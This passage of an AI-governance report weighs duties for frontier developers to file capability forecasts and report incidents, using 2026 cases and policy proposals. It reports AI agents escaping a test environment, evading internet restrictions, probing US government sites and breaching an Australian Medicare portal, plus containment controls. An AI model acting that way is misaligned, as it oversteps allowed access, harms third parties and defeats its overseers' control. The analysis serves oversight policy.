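- From the summer on, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google privately told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, about much faster progress than they had expected. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported these talks for Axios.
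- In the weeks before 3 December, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. *The New York Times* broke this story, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.
- On 2 December, the NSA publicly advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which can withstand quantum computers.
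- On 5 December, the two companies confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published.

The companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but by VandeHei's account, they believed they plausibly could with enough compute. That is an informal scaling forecast, and the government received it before the event it predicted. But the companies' surprise at their own progress suggests that any forecast they had filed earlier would have been too low.

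In the joint statement, the companies say they found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models and reported them promptly. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. There may be good security reasons for that, but without the dates, outsiders can't tell whether the companies took two days or two months to report the weaknesses. A confidential register would at least give the overseer the dates.

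The early warning seems to have been useful. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. Other organizations got public advice at a time when, according to the companies, there was no immediate threat. VandeHei calls the cooperation "smart, proactive thinking".

The reported request to pause is harder to assess, because VandeHei couldn't establish whether every company complied and the joint statement doesn't mention a pause. The statement also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026), relaying Reuters, reported that the question of restricting the research was still open on 7 December. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, which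 is a serious reason for restricting it. But, as in the economic models of disclosure, a company that expects reporting its findings to end a line of research has less reason to start the next one.

### OpenAI's forecast in August and its pause in September

OpenAI slowed its work twice in two months, first because of a model's possible capabilities and then because of an agent's actions.

On 7 August, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability in its upcoming Astra model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August, it announced a wider slowdown of its most advanced training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links this slowdown to an unreleased model's escape from its test environment. During that July incident, OpenAI agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that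 Astra had reached the critical threshold and that only trusted testers would at first have access to its strongest hacking abilities (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*).

The August warning was therefore right, and even governments without a private briefing could read it 25 days before OpenAI confirmed it. But "cannot rule out" fits a 5% chance as well as an 80% chance, so nobody can score the warning as a forecast. If OpenAI had filed a probability, officials would have known how urgently to prepare. OpenAI was already gathering evidence from smaller training runs to decide how to proceed, so a forecast based on that evidence would have taken little extra work.

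In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported for the Associated Press that the decision came hours after a disclosure on 25 September. An overseer with access to the computing logs could have checked which date was right.

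The 25 September disclosure concerned agents that went beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. OpenAI warned the agencies involved and said it was still reviewing the incidents. Condon's report doesn't mention any exposure of nonpublic information.

A forecast of Astra's hacking score could have shown that OpenAI needed to test the restrictions on a particular training run against a stronger model than before, though not whether those restrictions would hold. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Such a document would naturally include a forecast, along with the assumption that the model can't escape.

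By November, OpenAI was training these models without live internet access and had a central system that could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It had also added one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. These changes are substantial, but the company operates the controls itself. Meanwhile, California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI about its models' security and risks, and there were reports of a federal investigation, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

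### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's November article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

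The delay was at least nine weeks, from the last day of June to the first day of September, and could have been as long as 17 weeks. California gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, but a report to California's emergency office wouldn't necessarily have reached the Australian government. To protect the victims of an incident, a rule has to require developers to notify them or their government, as well as the developer's home regulator.

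The effect of a time limit also depends on when it starts. A 15-day limit would have shortened the delay a lot if OpenAI knew about the breach in June. But if it found the breach only in a later review, the limit would have started then, and most of the delay would have been due to poor monitoring. On 16 September the company disclosed six other incidents and a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). That suggests, but doesn't prove, that some warnings hadn't been reaching the right people.

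US law only partly covers such cases. Merken and Scarcella note that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. OpenAI was not yet a public company in September, though it was preparing to list its shares. Even for a public company, a small breach of a foreign government's portal might not be material to investors, even if it matters to that government. Members of Congress have proposed a broader duty to report dangerous behavior by AI models, such as attempts to evade human oversight.

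The Medicare case is evidence about delay in reporting a portal breach after it had happened, and no scaling curve would have predicted that breach.

### Which government sees the model first

In late September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models until US testers had reviewed them. Politico first reported the request, according to the Russian news site INFOX.ru (2026). Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes "Because they're American companies" as a reason for the request.

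The administration soon dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October report in the *Telegraph* that developers could again share models with the British institute before release. But a change of policy in Washington had put the institute's early access in doubt for about two weeks. The institute depends on companies' cooperation, so it could do little to counter the request. The EU's AI Office would have been in a stronger position because it can demand access under the AI Act.

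Putting US testers first can reasonably be defended. If a model can break into widely used software, the government that is told first can start fixing its own systems, and each additional recipient increases the risk that the details will leak.

A single overseer can miss things or have reasons to keep quiet. Britain's AI Security Institute has tracked AI hacking since 2023, and its tests helped show how far the April version of Mythos Preview had moved beyond the earlier one. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the largest gains on attacks with many steps, for which a single test score is least informative.

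VandeHei believes the NSA is the only federal agency with enough technical skill and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis. The NSA also breaks other countries' codes, so it could have an interest in keeping a newly found weakness secret. In December, however, it issued its public warning sooner than the companies expected.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, US officials already get some of the evidence that a disclosure duty would provide. A legal duty would add less for them than for officials in Britain or Australia, but it would define what companies must hand over and limit what officials may do with it.

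### What the known cases leave out

These public cases probably make incidents look more common, relative to unpublished forecasts, than they are. An agent that breaks into a website leaves traces on someone else's computer, so outsiders can discover the incident even if the developer says nothing. In September, for example, the AI evaluator Transluce reported an attempt on a US government site by agents that appeared to be OpenAI's, which the company had not confirmed. Outsiders have no similar way to discover a forecast that a company hasn't published.

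The public record may also omit warnings that worked. For example, a company could have told the NSA about a dangerous forecast and quietly delayed the model. Most of the known cases involve OpenAI or Anthropic, which both publish a fair amount about their own problems, so the lack of similar cases from other developers doesn't show that they told governments sooner.

Anthropic's July paper reported an attack on a proposed signature scheme and another on a weakened version of a cipher, neither of which put any system in use at risk. The paper looks like a clear sign of what was coming only in hindsight, after the December announcement. OpenAI's own review of the Hugging Face incident concluded that the company could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but the people who had to react didn't yet know which signals would matter.

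Suppose developers file 50 warnings in a year, each giving a 20% chance that a model will cross a dangerous threshold, and the probabilities are accurate. About ten models will cross. An investigator who starts with those ten will find a warning before each one and may conclude that officials ignored ten clear signals, even though the officials also received about 40 warnings for models that did not cross.

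Vague warnings are the most likely to look correct in hindsight. On 22 June, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes alliance (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned of a threat that was months rather than years away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies said that organizations had only months to prepare, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. Both warnings may have been sensible, but almost any serious attack in the following year would seem to confirm them. A forecast of how a named model will perform on a named test is much easier to prove wrong.

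### Which duty would have changed which case

| Case | Duty to file forecasts | Duty to report incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Earlier warning, but only if Anthropic's forecast anticipated the jump | No change |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | A dated estimate of what more compute could achieve | Little change, since nobody had attacked anything |
| Astra's hacking ability | A probability instead of "cannot rule out", probably before 7 August | No change |
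| OpenAI's September pause | Little change | Prompt notice to the government of the containment failure |
| Medicare breach | No change | Possibly weeks less delay, if the Australian government had to be among those notified |
| US request about British testing | No change unless the law also named the recipients | No change |

Astra is the strongest case for a duty to disclose forecasts, because the company had relevant evidence, the danger was specific and the answer came within weeks. Mythos Preview could be an equally strong case or a much weaker one, depending on what Anthropic's small runs had shown. For the September pause and the Medicare breach, only incident reporting would have made much difference.

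The cryptographic weaknesses don't fit well under either a duty to file forecasts before training or a duty to report incidents. A forecast could easily have missed them because they were discoveries, and they had caused no incident. The FDA's rule for worrying animal results would be a better model. Under a similar rule, a developer would have a fixed number of days to report a dangerous capability after finding it, even if nobody had used it. The companies reported these weaknesses voluntarily in 2026, but the rule would also have applied to a developer that preferred to say nothing.

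## Who proposes what, and what experts say

Most proposals for AI reporting would have developers disclose much less than their full scaling evidence. The proposals also differ on whether overseers most need a forecast, figures on how companies use AI in research, an auditor's opinion, or prompt notice when something goes wrong.

### Four figures that should agree

Belfield writes that before a large training run, a company could share information such as the expected dates, the compute, a description of the training data, and the capability level it expects, including whether the model will approach a risk threshold. The capability forecast would add the most to existing rules, since none requires one for a particular run.

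Belfield argues that an overseer can check a training run's duration, compute, amount of data and expected capability against one another, because scaling laws link them. For the planned run of 5×10^26 FLOP in the earlier hacking example, the developer might say it will use 100,000 chips for 145 days and 40 trillion tokens of text, and forecast that the model will solve 57 of the 100 exercises.

- **Duration:** If each chip sustains 4×10^14 operations per second, 100,000 chips will perform 5×10^26 operations in 145 days, as the developer says.
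- **Data:** Compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so the model should have about 2.1 trillion parameters, or 19 tokens per parameter. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* found that about 20 was the most efficient ratio, so this figure looks normal too.
- **Capability:** The straight line through the developer's small runs gives a score of 57 at this compute.

If the developer had forecast a score of 40, the overseer would have reason to question the forecast, because a model on the same line needs only 10^25 FLOP to score 40, a fiftieth of the planned compute.

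The capability check is the weakest of the three. It relies on results from small runs, which aren't on Belfield's list, so an overseer with only the four figures would have to compare the forecast with a public trend. The data check covers only pretraining. If a fifth of the compute went to reinforcement learning, the formula should account for 4×10^26 FLOP, so the developer would need to report the two phases separately.

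A developer could also understate every figure by the same proportion, and the figures would still be consistent with each other. Belfield's list would help expose this because it includes the computing cluster's location, ownership, size and main power source. With cooling, 100,000 chips might draw 140 megawatts. Satellite images often show gas turbines or grid connections on that scale, so a company would struggle to hide half its chips.

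### Who should receive the reports

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed two levels of access. Only governments would receive details of current and upcoming training runs, such as architecture, compute, data and training objectives. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive risk assessments, reports of incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and descriptions of safeguards. A developer would get this information only if it contributed its own.

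A forecast of hacking skill could belong at either level, since it describes both an upcoming run and a dangerous capability. Kolt and colleagues accept that the categories overlap and don't define a precise boundary. But their second level covers systems that already show a dangerous ability, so a forecast could reasonably be shared only with governments until the model exists. That would be safer if rivals sometimes take more risks when they can see one another's progress, as the race models discussed earlier predict.

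They also say a government body that receives reports needs good information security, technical competence, independence, and the resources and authority to act. California's emergency office probably lacks technical competence, and the NSA's codebreaking makes its independence doubtful.

### Reports on AI that builds AI

Many of the proposals from 2026 concern how far companies have handed their own research over to AI. The *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November explains the worry that more capable AI can do more research, which can produce still more capable AI, and that progress could become too fast for anyone to measure capabilities and test safeguards in time. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers see the start of such a loop, while others see ordinary tools in a process that people still run.

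Anthropic has voluntarily published some figures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites the company's report that Claude led 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that such totals can hide research that AI runs from start to finish. Suppose a company has 20 lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 52 of the 200 tasks, or 26%. AI could lead two or three tasks in every line, or all ten tasks in five lines and two tasks elsewhere. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* therefore proposes that companies report the level of automation for each type of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. It notes that California's Government Operations Agency has recommended making similar reporting mandatory.

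Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report details that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies. A company would report how long its models work without human steering, what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how much of its internal run-time compute goes to internally used models. It would also report scores on a few relevant benchmarks with each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The compute figures would need to stay confidential, because rivals that saw a company shift a lot of compute to internal research might feel pressure to do the same.

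In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed a federal system based on similar ideas. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would cover developers that have started or finished a training run of at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file confidential reports every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they had automated research. The main figures would be ones an examiner can audit, such as the share of compute used for autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person checks. The proposal would penalize knowingly false statements but would never punish a company for a truthful disclosure alone. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that ARI followed in October with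 a framework to give the federal government more information about AI's role in developing new models.

Under the August plan, the government would learn how a company's research is changing, but not what the company expects its next model to do. ARI also wants safety standards to rest on actual capabilities and conduct, "not hypothetical or supposed capabilities", so a forecast that a planned model will cross a dangerous threshold might have little effect. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) comes closer to calling for scaling evidence, because it recommends that governments track improvements in algorithmic efficiency and estimate how much progress each extra unit of research effort brings.

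### Keeping the option to stop

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) worries that governments may one day want to restrain AI development and find that they no longer can. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips in a single cluster can run it, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Preventing the training of a dangerous model is therefore much easier than containing the model afterwards.

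At a minimum, Barnett wants mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stockpiles of AI hardware, with protection for whistleblowers. Governments could add resident inspectors, as at nuclear plants. Barnett's argument implies that the warning would often come too late if companies reported capabilities only after training, so they would also have to report forecasts.

Algorithmic progress could also make any duty with a fixed compute threshold obsolete. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about four years at the slowest rate, and in about 13 months at the fastest.

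Barnett acknowledges that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that nobody knows where the point of no return is. With mandatory reports, officials would have more time but might still not know when to act.

### Narrower duties in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several reporting duties. A House bill of 25 June 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). In September senators debated whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Officials could use that power to ask for a forecast. Another measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements (Gold, *Senators move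 to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026).

Some advocates think disclosure is too weak by itself. A coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders in a letter for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). METR was more cautious in its comment on the White House's AI Action Plan, recommending that the government prepare to require reports on training runs and consider doing so if circumstances warranted.

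### Auditors instead of a government file

Under Ball's plan, state-authorized private bodies would oversee developers that opt in. Those developers would get some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, and the government wouldn't need its own copy of their scaling evidence. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let leading companies set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards.

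The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on testers those companies select. ARI would start with government examiners and bring in accredited private firms only once enough capable ones existed. To keep those firms independent, it would route developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator and cap the share of revenue a firm could earn from any one developer. In the last phase, each developer would choose one firm for each type of risk, and the government would assign another.

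In a 2026 investigation, Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access to private evidence. After months of work, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI's work on AI research.

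Anthropic had said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, which it sets at twice the earlier rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as evidence that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation. The interval also includes rates well below two, so Anthropic's more cautious wording is defensible. An outsider would find this hard to settle because Anthropic redacted parts of the public report. If disclosure were a legal duty, the overseer would at least see the full version, and the company couldn't refuse the investigation.

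### Testing finished models and reporting incidents

Another alternative is to test models once they exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) summarizes an OpenAI proposal to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the government's leading institution for evaluating models and measuring how far AI is improving itself. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. Tests measure a real model, so the results don't depend on whether a scaling trend continues. But developers can start using a model internally before it is tested, and results can be misleading if testers fail to draw out the model's full capabilities.

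Public tests have problems too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that models are reaching the top scores on many benchmarks and that independent testing doesn't always confirm developers' results. Secret tests leave outsiders with even less to check. A 2026 executive order created a classified government assessment, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the administration hadn't published its framework for AI models, so the public didn't know which models it covered. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) argues that private disclosure alone can't create the trust and accountability that public information does. This is a good reason to publish results after a delay, but it doesn't justify waiting until release to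 tell an overseer.

A narrower duty would make companies report only after something had gone wrong. ARI's *Policy Recommendations* supported a federal incident reporting system before the group published its broader blueprint. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose using existing securities filings to report AI risks and incidents that matter to investors. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) say in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* that stories of a runaway superintelligence don't belong in corporate filings. Anthropic came close to that subject in its filing a year later, when it warned about how quickly AI was speeding up its research. Securities law can therefore lead companies to disclose some forecasts, but only if they sell securities to the public and investors would care about the forecasts.

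FAS's *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes an intermediate approach in which a developer or tester that finds a dangerous capability shares its evaluation results with the people who could respond, before anyone misuses the model. This would suit discoveries such as the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026, but the disclosure would still come after training.

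### What developers support and oppose

Developers generally support some transparency, and OpenAI registered its GPT-4 predictions voluntarily. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that current systems show early signs of AI accelerating its own development. The blueprint proposes a federal law that would adopt the main duties of several state laws and then override the states.

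In July 2025, Anthropic proposed that large developers publish a safety framework, name an officer responsible for it and confirm before deploying a model that they have implemented the framework. The company argued against rigid government standards because evaluation methods become outdated within months. That is a fair objection to a law that names 100 particular hacking exercises, but a law could instead require only that forecasts include a date, a probability and an error range, and let the regulator update the tests.

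In its March 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan, Google urged the US government to oppose broad disclosure requirements that would reveal trade secrets, let competitors copy products or show adversaries how to get around safeguards. A confidential forecast without the training recipe would avoid most of these risks. Better confidentiality would do less to answer Meta's objection. Meta refused to sign the EU Code in July 2025, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Neither company was objecting specifically to confidential capability forecasts.

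### The factual disagreements

Each position depends on a belief that evidence could support or undermine.

| Position | Belief it depends on | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Share forecasts before training | Private scaling evidence predicts dangerous skills well enough to help people prepare | Developers' forecasts do no better than public trend lines |
| Report how far AI has automated research | More automation leads to faster progress, and companies can measure it | Automation keeps rising for years but progress doesn't speed up |
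| Report early to keep the option to stop | Governments can't reliably contain a dangerous model after training | A dependable way to prove that every copy is gone |
| Rely on private auditors | Auditors report bad news about companies that choose them | Auditors that the government assigns find more problems at the same companies |
| Test finished models | Serious harm rarely happens before testing, and tests find the important abilities | Serious harm from models in training or internal use |
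| Report incidents only | Early incidents will be small enough to learn from | A first major incident that causes a catastrophe |

The case for testing only finished models is already weaker because an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment in July 2026. Waiting to see whether the incidents-only position is wrong carries the most risk, because the evidence against it would be a catastrophe.

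### What surveys of experts can show

The largest relevant survey is *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), by Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues. They asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures on how well each would reduce serious risks and whether it was technically feasible. The experts worked in fields including AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons risks and discrimination. Three measures won more than 60% agreement in all four areas of risk that the survey covered:

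- reporting safety incidents and sharing security information
- having third parties audit models before deployment
- assessing risks before deployment.

More than 40% of the experts also included each of these in their preferred combination of measures.

These results show support for outside scrutiny, but none of the three measures would require developers to file scaling forecasts before training. An expert could support an audit of a finished model and still think a forecast of the next one is worthless. The percentages are also imprecise. Even with a random sample of 76, a result of 60% would have a margin of error of about 11 points, and the researchers didn't choose their experts at random.

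An earlier survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, asked 92 experts whether they agreed with 50 statements about what labs building very general AI should do, and 51 responded. Several practices each had 98% agreement, including risk assessments, dangerous capability assessments, and third-party audits. But experts who think labs should adopt a practice may not think the law should require it, and people who already favored safety measures may have been more willing to respond.

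The newest evidence comes from *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 study based on interviews with 25 AI researchers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that 14 of them ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Almost all favored transparency-based measures, but they were split on whether regulators should set red lines. This survey is the closest of the three to this report's question, but "transparency" could mean anything from a public summary to a complete file of failed fits.

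Experts can say a lot about feasibility. Someone who manages large training runs knows whether the company already writes a forecast, how long it would take to list the rejected fits, and which figures would reveal the training recipe. Experts' judgment about effects is much weaker evidence, because no government has yet required these forecasts and there are no results to learn from. A better survey would ask for predictions that can be checked later, such as the probability that developers' confidential forecasts will beat a public trend line over the first two years, or that companies will run fewer studies of dangerous capabilities once they have to disclose the results.
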